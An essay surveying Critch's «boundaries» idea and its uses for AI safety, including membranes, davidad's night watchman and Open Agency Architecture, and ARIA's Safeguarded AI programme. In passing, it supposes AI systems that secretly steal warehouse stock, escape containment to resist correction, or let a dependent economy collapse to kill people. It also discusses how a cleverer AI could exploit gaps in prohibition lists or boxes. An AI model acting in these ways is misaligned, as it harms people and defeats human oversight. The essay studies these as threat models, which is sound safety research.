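Suppose a manager thinks of a warehouse as a number of boxes, ten of which leave each day. If there are 100 today, the manager predicts 90 tomorrow, and a count would confirm this. Then the AI system that runs the warehouse starts sending three more out of the back door each day. The manager still predicts 90, but a count would find 87, and the manager can no longer plan. Critch regards this as a kind of boundary violation, because details that the manager could safely ignore before are now affecting what the manager is trying to predict.

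Unlike the restatement of corrigibility, this gives developers something to measure. If they knew Abstr and T′, they could penalise an AI for widening the gap between the two sides. But the gap only measures surprise. If the AI empties the boxes and leaves them on the shelves, the two sides stay equal and it receives no penalty. If it finds an honest buyer for three more boxes, the gap is as large as it was for the theft. To distinguish these cases, developers would need a picture that includes what the boxes contain and who owns them, and to choose that picture they would have to know what the manager cares about.

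### Scoped consequentialism

A consequentialist judges actions by their results alone. This is dangerous in an AI system, because for many goals the best results come from escaping containment and preventing correction. Critch instead proposes "scoped consequentialism", in which an agent has a goal and a scope, and pursues the goal using only reasoning and actions within the scope. Many jobs already have a scope that limits how the work gets done, and sometimes even what the worker should think about.

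Critch gives the example of an electrician, for whom the resident is by default a boundary around the home. Once the resident agrees to some repairs, those repairs become a boundary between the electrician and the rest of the resident's life. An electrician who sneaks in to unplug a heater crosses the first boundary, even if this would prevent an electrical problem. One who hacks the thermostat to e-mail the resident's mother from the resident's account crosses the second. But if the electrician overhears a phone call about *Game of Thrones* and makes a joke, the resident can just laugh. Critch thinks there is even some comfort in a small crossing that turns out to be fine.

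He warns against building the scope into the goal as a penalty. Suppose an ordinary repair is worth 10 points, a better one that requires snooping in the bedroom is worth 14, and the penalty for snooping is 3. The electrician will snoop, because 14 − 3 is more than 10. A scope rules out snooping, whereas a higher penalty would still allow it for a valuable enough repair.

Part of this is usable in practice, because developers can restrict which files, accounts and tools an AI system can reach without a theory of human values. But the thermostat hacker works only on electrical equipment. Critch objects to the e-mails because they don't contribute to the purpose of the work, but neither does the joke, which may convey as many bits as a short e-mail. The difference is that the resident would mind the e-mails, which is a fact about the resident's preferences. Critch also doesn't explain how to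 train a system to keep its reasoning within a scope.

### The remaining problems

Containment means confining an AI to a few approved output channels. Critch advises defining the AI's box by the flow of information, and not relying on the AI to stay inside because people would prefer it. He discusses mild optimisation (getting an AI to stop when it has done enough) and impact regularisation (penalising it for side effects) together. In his view, "enough" usually means enough to keep some living system going, such as food for a person, and "too much" often means crossing a boundary, as when someone destroys a park to build a road.

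In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the players are copies who will make the same choice. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player who takes her twin's choice as fixed will defect. Under functional decision theory, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, she instead chooses as if she were setting the output of the procedure that both of them run, so she cooperates. Critch also concludes that she should cooperate. He argues that no Markov blanket makes her independent of her twin, so they are one organism for this decision.

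By Critch's own formula, though, the blanket exists. Once we know the state of the first twin's mind, knowing the state of the second's doesn't help us predict what the first will do, so infiltration is zero. The twins match because they started out alike, and no information has to pass between them. They share an algorithm, and Critch notes in Part 3a that functional decision theory leaves open how to draw boundaries between algorithms.

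### Nutrients and viruses

In a comment on Critch's first post, romeostevensit remarked that boundaries typically need holes to be useful. A cell, for example, has to let in nutrients and keep out viruses. If boundaries are more basic than preferences, we should be able to tell nutrients from viruses without referring to the cell's preferences.

Critch's definition offers a way to tell nutrients from viruses without referring to the cell's preferences. Nutrients help the cell's decision rule survive, while a virus that turns the cell into a virus factory ends it. This distinction works better than one based on the route of entry, because many viruses, like the parasite that tricks a paramecium into opening up, get in through receptors that the cell uses for its own purposes.

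It is hard to say which decision rule ends when a virus infects a cell. A decision rule can be any function of the cell's interior and boundary, and once the virus gets in, its genes are part of the interior. A rule that describes the general chemistry of cells predicts the behavior of an infected cell as well as that of a healthy one, so it still applies after infection. To say that the virus ended the cell's rule, we have to pick a narrower rule, such as "maintain and copy this cell". Biologists can justify that choice by what cells evolved to do, but choosing a rule for a person is much harder. Good education and brainwashing both change how someone decides, and most of us would tell them apart by asking what the person wanted or would endorse on reflection.

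### Babies, the dying and property

One commenter on Part 3a asked how boundaries come into existence. A person has none just before conception and presumably has them all by some later age, but it's unclear whether that age is 10, 15 or 20. Someone who is dying may lose agency over years. The commenter also imagined two people locked in a tiny closet, who can't have personal space but still need some way to get along.

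Critch's definition can accommodate boundaries that form and fade gradually, because infiltration comes in degrees. But it would measure infiltration when the relevant change is in a person's authority to open their own boundary. This authority grows in childhood and shrinks in a long illness, and Critch's formulas don't include it. A toddler's skin and senses separate inside from outside about as well as an adult's do, yet the parents decide about vaccinations. A heavily sedated patient hardly responds to anything, so they would have an excellent boundary by Critch's measure.

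Property raises a similar problem. Critch thinks a directed Markov blanket could describe the boundary between two companies' bank accounts. An observer could detect this boundary, since the money normally moves only on the owner's instructions. But it exists because banks and courts act as if it does, and they could have adopted other rules. Like a language, it is real and observable, but it depends on convention, so counting bits can't settle who is entitled to what. Critch mentions that a landlord may have the right to let the electrician in, depending on the lease. If two landlords have never used their keys, their flats will look the same to someone counting bits, even if only one landlord has that right.

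The commenter who asked about babies also complained more generally that boundaries work so well for coordination that people start to treat them as ends in themselves and end up lonely, like people so pleased with their cars that they never get out. Critch had written that living systems "sometimes do funky things like opening up their boundaries", which the commenter compared to calling it funky to get out of a car. The commenter thought it would be better to ask which boundaries are effective, given people's situation and goals.

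Critch has a partial defence. Conversation and touch reach people through their senses, so closeness needn't count as leakage, and his discussion of embryos treats openness as part of what makes cooperation possible. But if people should choose their boundaries to suit their goals, then goals come first, which reverses his claim that boundaries come before goals. That claim is least plausible for persuasion, upbringing and property, and most plausible for bodies, since it is usually clear that stabbing someone would be a violation without asking what they want.

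### What Critch did with the idea next

Critch planned to end the *«Boundaries» Sequence* with a post on existential risk, but it never appeared there. He ends Part 3b, the last post in the sequence, by saying that he has a few ideas but hasn't decided what comes next.

Critch later used the concept in *Acausal normalcy*, a March 2023 post about acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate reach agreements by reasoning about one another. He argues that one-on-one trades are not the most efficient way to take part in an acausal economy, and recommends looking for norms that hold across all of it. He thinks respect for boundaries is probably one of these norms.

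In a comment under *Acausal normalcy*, Critch gave another reason to think boundaries are more fundamental than utility. Before combining the utilities of several beings, someone has to decide whether the beings should merge, and how far. He cited Garrabrant's observation that adding utilities is like having no boundary between people, while multiplying them is like having one. Suppose two people are sharing 10 units, and each ends up with zero utility if they fail to agree. The first gets two points of utility from each unit and the second gets one. The sum of their utilities is largest if the first takes everything. The product, which is Nash's rule, is largest if they take 5 each, and falls to zero if either gets nothing. This argument is stronger than the one about counting bits, because anyone combining utilities must first decide whose they are, but it doesn't settle where one being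 stops and the next begins.

By 2024 Critch was working on medical uses of AI. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he wrote that health is meaningful at many scales, from cells and families to countries and perhaps civilizations. He thought that, when healthy, they all share "self-sustenance, harmony with others, and flexible but functional boundaries".

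## Membranes as a specification of safety

While Critch was turning to medicine, two others tried to make his idea into a test that an AI system could pass or fail. Chris Lakin, who writes on LessWrong as Chipmonk, collected the existing work on boundaries, added to it and organised workshops. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as "davidad", made boundaries part of a plan for controlling very powerful AI, and later ran a British government research programme that grew out of that plan. Both hoped to specify safety without first specifying human values.

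### Lakin's membranes

Lakin found that the word "boundaries" confused people. Someone who complains that yelling crosses their boundaries is stating a rule about how others should treat them, which Lakin would call a preference. The word also covers lines that nobody maintains, such as the one between two similar concepts. In *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* (2023), he proposes "membrane" for a boundary that a living system maintains and would die without, such as a bacterium's. Nobody can "set" a membrane by announcing it. If they could, Lakin told a commenter, he could draw a boundary around the commenter and shoot anyone he disliked who tried to talk to them.

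Requiring maintenance would exclude stones, which Critch's formulas include. It may also exclude things Critch wanted to keep, such as work/life balance, where Lakin can't see a membrane. Critch had considered the term "membranes" and rejected it. He replied that LessWrong readers underestimate how many social norms concern boundaries, and that he hoped to teach people that norms are often about when and how to cross one.

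In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), Lakin claims that much of an agent's safety may consist in preserving its membrane. A bacterium survives only while its membrane holds, a nation is sovereign only if nobody invades it, and a mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. He suggests that people might agree on a minimal membrane for each being they value. He limits the claim to bare safety and autonomy, and concedes that intact membranes won't cover all of safety.

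These examples show at most that an intact membrane is necessary for a person's safety. A specification needs it to be sufficient, and most of Lakin's critics deny that it is.

### The night watchman and the Open Agency Architecture

On Twitter in August 2022, davidad proposed a "night-watchman singleton", an AI with no rival that would guarantee its citizens a baseline of security and do nothing else. The citizens could include AIs. Anyone could then have their own AI, because the watchman would stop them from going to war. The watchman's utility would be the lowest score among its citizens. A citizen would score 0 if nobody violated their boundary and they had baseline access to natural resources, and less than 0 otherwise.

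Suppose three citizens score 0, −2 and −9. The watchman's utility is −9, and helping the other two can't make up for the third citizen's suffering. But if nobody can help the third citizen, the watchman has no reason to protect the others from harm that would leave their scores above −9. It would need a further rule, such as raising the lowest score first, then the next lowest, and so on. As davidad himself pointed out, the danger is that everything depends on the watchman never failing.

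In December 2022, davidad proposed the Open Agency Architecture, which gives the AI much less freedom. People build a formal model of the world, and language models help them express what they want in its terms. A confined superintelligent system proposes plans for limited tasks over limited periods. People accept a plan only if they can verify, within the model, that it meets their safety criteria, one of which is that it doesn't violate humans' natural boundaries. Lakin gathered davidad's statements about this in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023).

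The design relies on what davidad calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions). He supposes that there is a set of humanly understandable features of possible histories such that existential safety is highly probable if all the features are near 0. He also supposes that scientifically attainable technology could feasibly keep them at 0. Each feature works as a prohibition, and most would forbid crossing some Markov blanket.

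Respecting membranes requires far less of an AI than understanding human values does. Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin (2023) report in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that davidad would expect this specification to save people from violence and pandemics, but not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

### What counts as piercing

A reader of Lakin's 2024 post asked what "piercing" a membrane meant, and listed seven awkward cases. In reply, davidad compared two models of a person and their surroundings. In the first, the boundary holds, so the outside world affects the interior only through the proper channels. The second is the best model that divides the world into the same parts but lets any part affect any other. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse, relative to the second's, than they would have been without the action.

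Suppose the first model gives someone a 0.999 probability of being alive tomorrow, and somebody stabs them to death tonight. The model's error is about 10 bits, while a model that can take the knife into account has an error close to 0. If the person instead dies of an unpredictable heart attack, both models have an error of about 10 bits, so the membrane hasn't been pierced. The definition also detects a poisoning that is certain to happen, which Critch's infiltration scores as zero, as long as the first model describes typical people and so doesn't predict the poisoning.

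These are davidad's verdicts on the seven cases:

| Action | Does it pierce? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech uses the normal channel of the senses; a sound that caused damage would pierce |
| Destroying all their food sources | Almost surely not | Prohibitions on piercing leave this out, so an AI needs separate goals, such as providing food and clean water |
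| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help has no counterfactual impact |
| Enclosing their house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets, so the model now predicts wrongly |
| Giving them food they would have bought | Probably not | They have the usual control over whether to accept it |
| Offering a bad trade they will accept because of an ad | Definitely not | The offer exploits their tendencies without corrupting them |
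| Showing them the ad | Maybe | It depends on whether the ad influences decisions in ways typical of human interaction |

The verdicts on food and concrete are hard to reconcile. Concrete breaks the usual link between setting off down the street and getting there, just as destroying all the food breaks the usual link between going to the kitchen and eating. Which of these counts depends on how much of ordinary life the first model includes, which somebody has to decide. The comparison with what would have happened anyway also has the unpleasant result that a prisoner has less protection than a free person, since, as davidad notes, more concrete around someone who is already effectively imprisoned wouldn't pierce anything.

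Another commenter asked whether withholding the cure would still be acceptable if the disease was about to violate the patient's boundary. By davidad's definition it would be, because the person with the cure does nothing. But the night watchman loses utility whenever a citizen's boundary fails, so it has a reason to step in. Two AIs that both "respect boundaries" could therefore behave quite differently, depending on whether they treat boundaries as limits on their plans or as something to protect.

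As for the ad, davidad calls it "a weak point" of the concept, since even familiar kinds of advertising are already pretty bad. He suggests forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Human-level AIs in a sandbox would reject any proposed action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. This would rule out superhuman doctors and teachers as well as salesmen. He also suggests a formal criterion for deception, but this requires a model of what people believe, and he concedes that treating mental states as beliefs isn't fully accurate. Such a model would also bring back much of the guesswork about minds that boundaries were meant to avoid.

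### The surgeon's knife

A surgeon who removes a tumour cuts through the patient's skin just as an attacker does. In their dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin and davidad (2024) use this case to explain boundary protocols, which are procedures that let people cross a boundary without violating it. Without a protocol, an overzealous protector could stop the operation, and neither the patient nor the surgeon could do anything about it. Davidad thought Critch's full vision of such protocols would be strictly better than his own version of boundaries, but he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

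Consent is the obvious protocol, but a formal version has to distinguish real consent from consent obtained by pressure or trickery. Critch's decision rules aren't enough to make this distinction, since a parasite can get a paramecium to open up by following the paramecium's own rule. Lakin also says that consent doesn't always cancel a violation.

Evan Miyazono, who organised the workshops with Lakin, raised harder cases in a comment under the dialogue. He asked whether euthanasia always violates a boundary, and how much alcohol, or carbon dioxide from their own breath, a person may put into somebody else. He suggested that where several boundaries are possible, people might have to choose among them based on preferences, customs and local laws. This would make systems easier to introduce, because developers could start from the boundaries the law already protects. It would also mean that,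 in these cases, boundaries are no more fundamental than preferences.

When Lakin asked what else davidad wanted from the idea, he said he wanted to formalise prohibitions on harming people, on disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, on excluding them from cooperation. Even an AI that predicted humans so well that it saw them as background characters could use boundaries to pick them out, and then treat them as players in a cooperative game. He said he hadn't thought much about this yet.

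### Objections to membranes as a safety standard

One commenter under Lakin's 2024 post doubted that any reasonably precise membrane could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. It is easy to think of ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing a small membrane. If a person claimed a larger one, such as an entire US state, others would have to pierce it all the time, so safety would depend on implied consent rather than on the membrane. Another participant objected that this was an unproven claim about all possible membranes.

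The critic had no proof, but davidad's own verdicts support the first half of the argument, because by his definition one can starve people to death without piercing their boundaries. He would fill such gaps by adding a handful of goals, such as food, clean water and a breathable atmosphere. That is reasonable if the gaps are few and people can find them in advance.

One commenter challenges that assumption with a hypothetical case. Bob wants to hurt Steve, so he creates minds that Steve would care about and hurts them without telling him. This changes nothing inside Steve's membrane, and Bob needs only his old memories of Steve to do it. The commenter accepts that we could patch this hole but argues that an AI cleverer than us would find others. The commenter thinks it would be better to choose a goal that gives the AI no wish to hurt Steve, for example by giving each person real influence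 over any preferences the AI adopts about them.

A partial reply to the case of Bob is that the new minds, if they can suffer, could have protected boundaries of their own, and davidad did allow for AIs among the watchman's citizens. Hurting them might then be a violation, whether or not Steve finds out. But this requires deciding which minds count, which can't be done with information theory. The reply also doesn't answer the commenter's main point, that a list of prohibitions is a poor defence against a more intelligent opponent searching for what the list omits. The Open Agency Architecture is meant to avoid that contest by keeping the AI in a box and checking its plans. The commenter compares Steve inside a membrane to humans guarding an AI in a box, and thinks the membrane and the box would fail for the same reason.

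A reader commenting on Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin's post argued that no finite list of prohibitions would secure humanity's future, and gave three cases. A surgeon rightly crosses a patient's boundary. Killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right by most people's standards. And an AI could automate the whole economy, wait until humans had forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining it, which would kill everyone without crossing anyone's boundary.

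Lakin answered the first case by appealing to consent. For the economy case, he suggested that people who make a promise give away a piece of themselves, so an AI that broke a promise to support people would be stealing from them. This works only if the AI made a promise. Davidad's proposed extra goals handle the case better, because people would still need food and water. On Hitler, Lakin wondered whether the theory should minimise total boundary violations, but he disliked how close this came to utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total good they produce.

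Robert Nozick discussed that choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a line around each person in moral space and asked when others may cross it, and whether compensating the person is enough. He also distinguished a "utilitarianism of rights", which would violate one person's rights to prevent worse violations elsewhere, from "side constraints", which forbid the violation whatever it would prevent. The night watchman is closer to the utilitarianism of rights, because it would push one citizen down to −3 to save another from −9. The Open Agency Architecture, which rejects plans that break a rule, is nearer to side constraints. The phrase "night watchman" also comes from Nozick, as davidad acknowledges.

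Another difficulty comes from republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit, who hold that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Similarly, a night watchman could leave every boundary intact and still dominate everyone, and no measure of piercing would detect this.

### The 2024 workshops

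Lakin and Miyazono organised two workshops to make the idea more precise. The first ran from 10 to 12 February 2024, and Lakin reported in his newsletter that Critch, Garrabrant, davidad, Demski, Beck and others attended. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $40,000 for further projects. The second workshop, in April, was meant to develop the mathematics, and many participants were category theorists, who study how mathematical structures fit together. Few people attended both workshops, and davidad could not come to the second.

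The April participants wrote several short pieces, including one on nondeterminism and one on generalising a law of control theory, but they did not agree on a definition of a boundary. *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (Topos Institute, 2024), written by one of the participants, describes the difficulty. After a talk by Nathaniel Virgo on control theory, a small group listed his main terms and symbols and found that each of them had been translating these into a different kind of mathematics. They ended up negotiating what "system" and "dynamics" meant, when they had come to define "boundary" and "boundary violation".

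The group then proposed definitions in which each system has an interface through which it can connect to others, and an interaction combines several interfaces into one. They had not yet defined a state space, time, or a part of a system, all of which Critch's definition needs. In the dialogue, davidad had already called Critch's single universal clock inadequate and said he would rather record only which events causally precede which.

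### Boundaries in Safeguarded AI

The programme davidad ran was part of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. When the programme opened, Lakin put its budget at more than $74 million over four years. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the original aim was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in uses such as balancing an electricity grid. This design resembled the Open Agency Architecture, and boundaries could have supplied some of the limits.

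The programme has since moved away from that aim. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad says frontier models had improved so fast that he no longer saw much value in funding a team to train specialised ones. He wanted to put more into general tools for proving things about software, hardware and other systems. He doesn't mention boundaries. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids and other critical infrastructure. A firewall is one of Critch's examples of a boundary, but this one would protect a network and wouldn't require any theory of living systems.

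In spring 2026 davidad handed the programme over to Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, and ARIA made him its technical advisor. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She plans to concentrate on verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. Boundaries in Critch's sense don't appear in the thesis.

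Ammann's example of a safety specification limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. Like davidad's definition of piercing, it uses a counterfactual, but it doesn't define harm. To define it, Ammann wants to ask the people affected what risks they would accept and combine their answers, perhaps with bargaining solutions. The programme therefore now plans to elicit preferences, which Lakin and davidad had hoped to avoid, at least for basic safety.

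Lakin's work also seems to have slowed. The posts he lists in *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety* are mostly from 2023 and 2024, and he last updated his LessWrong guide to the topic in July 2024, though he brought the idea up again in July 2025 under a new proposal for a night watchman.

### Neyman's night watchman

That proposal came from Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), Neyman suggests that leading powers such as the United States and China jointly build a superintelligent AI to keep the peace. It would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences. National governments would still handle murders and other smaller-scale crimes.

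Neyman takes the night watchman from Nozick, not directly from the work on boundaries. He learned only after writing the post that davidad and the researcher Eric Drexler had been considering a very similar idea in 2022. Neyman's watchman protects states, whereas davidad's protects each citizen. Neyman doesn't use Markov blankets or any other formal definition. A treaty would set the terms, and he accepts that China might demand an exception for Taiwan and that the powers might have to grant it.

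His critics raised the same problem with borders that Critch's critics had. One asked what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests, or if a persecuted region tried to secede from a state that was committing genocide. A treaty could settle some of these cases in advance, but the borders would then be a result of negotiation.

Neyman also wants the watchman to prevent extortion in negotiations between states, which would remove the advantage that threats give under Nash's rule. Another commenter asked what the fallback would be once war was impossible. The commenter thought it could be existing property rights on Earth, but that an equivalent was hard to find for unclaimed resources in space. Critch's answer, that each side can withdraw behind its own boundary, doesn't help there, because nobody has a boundary in space yet.
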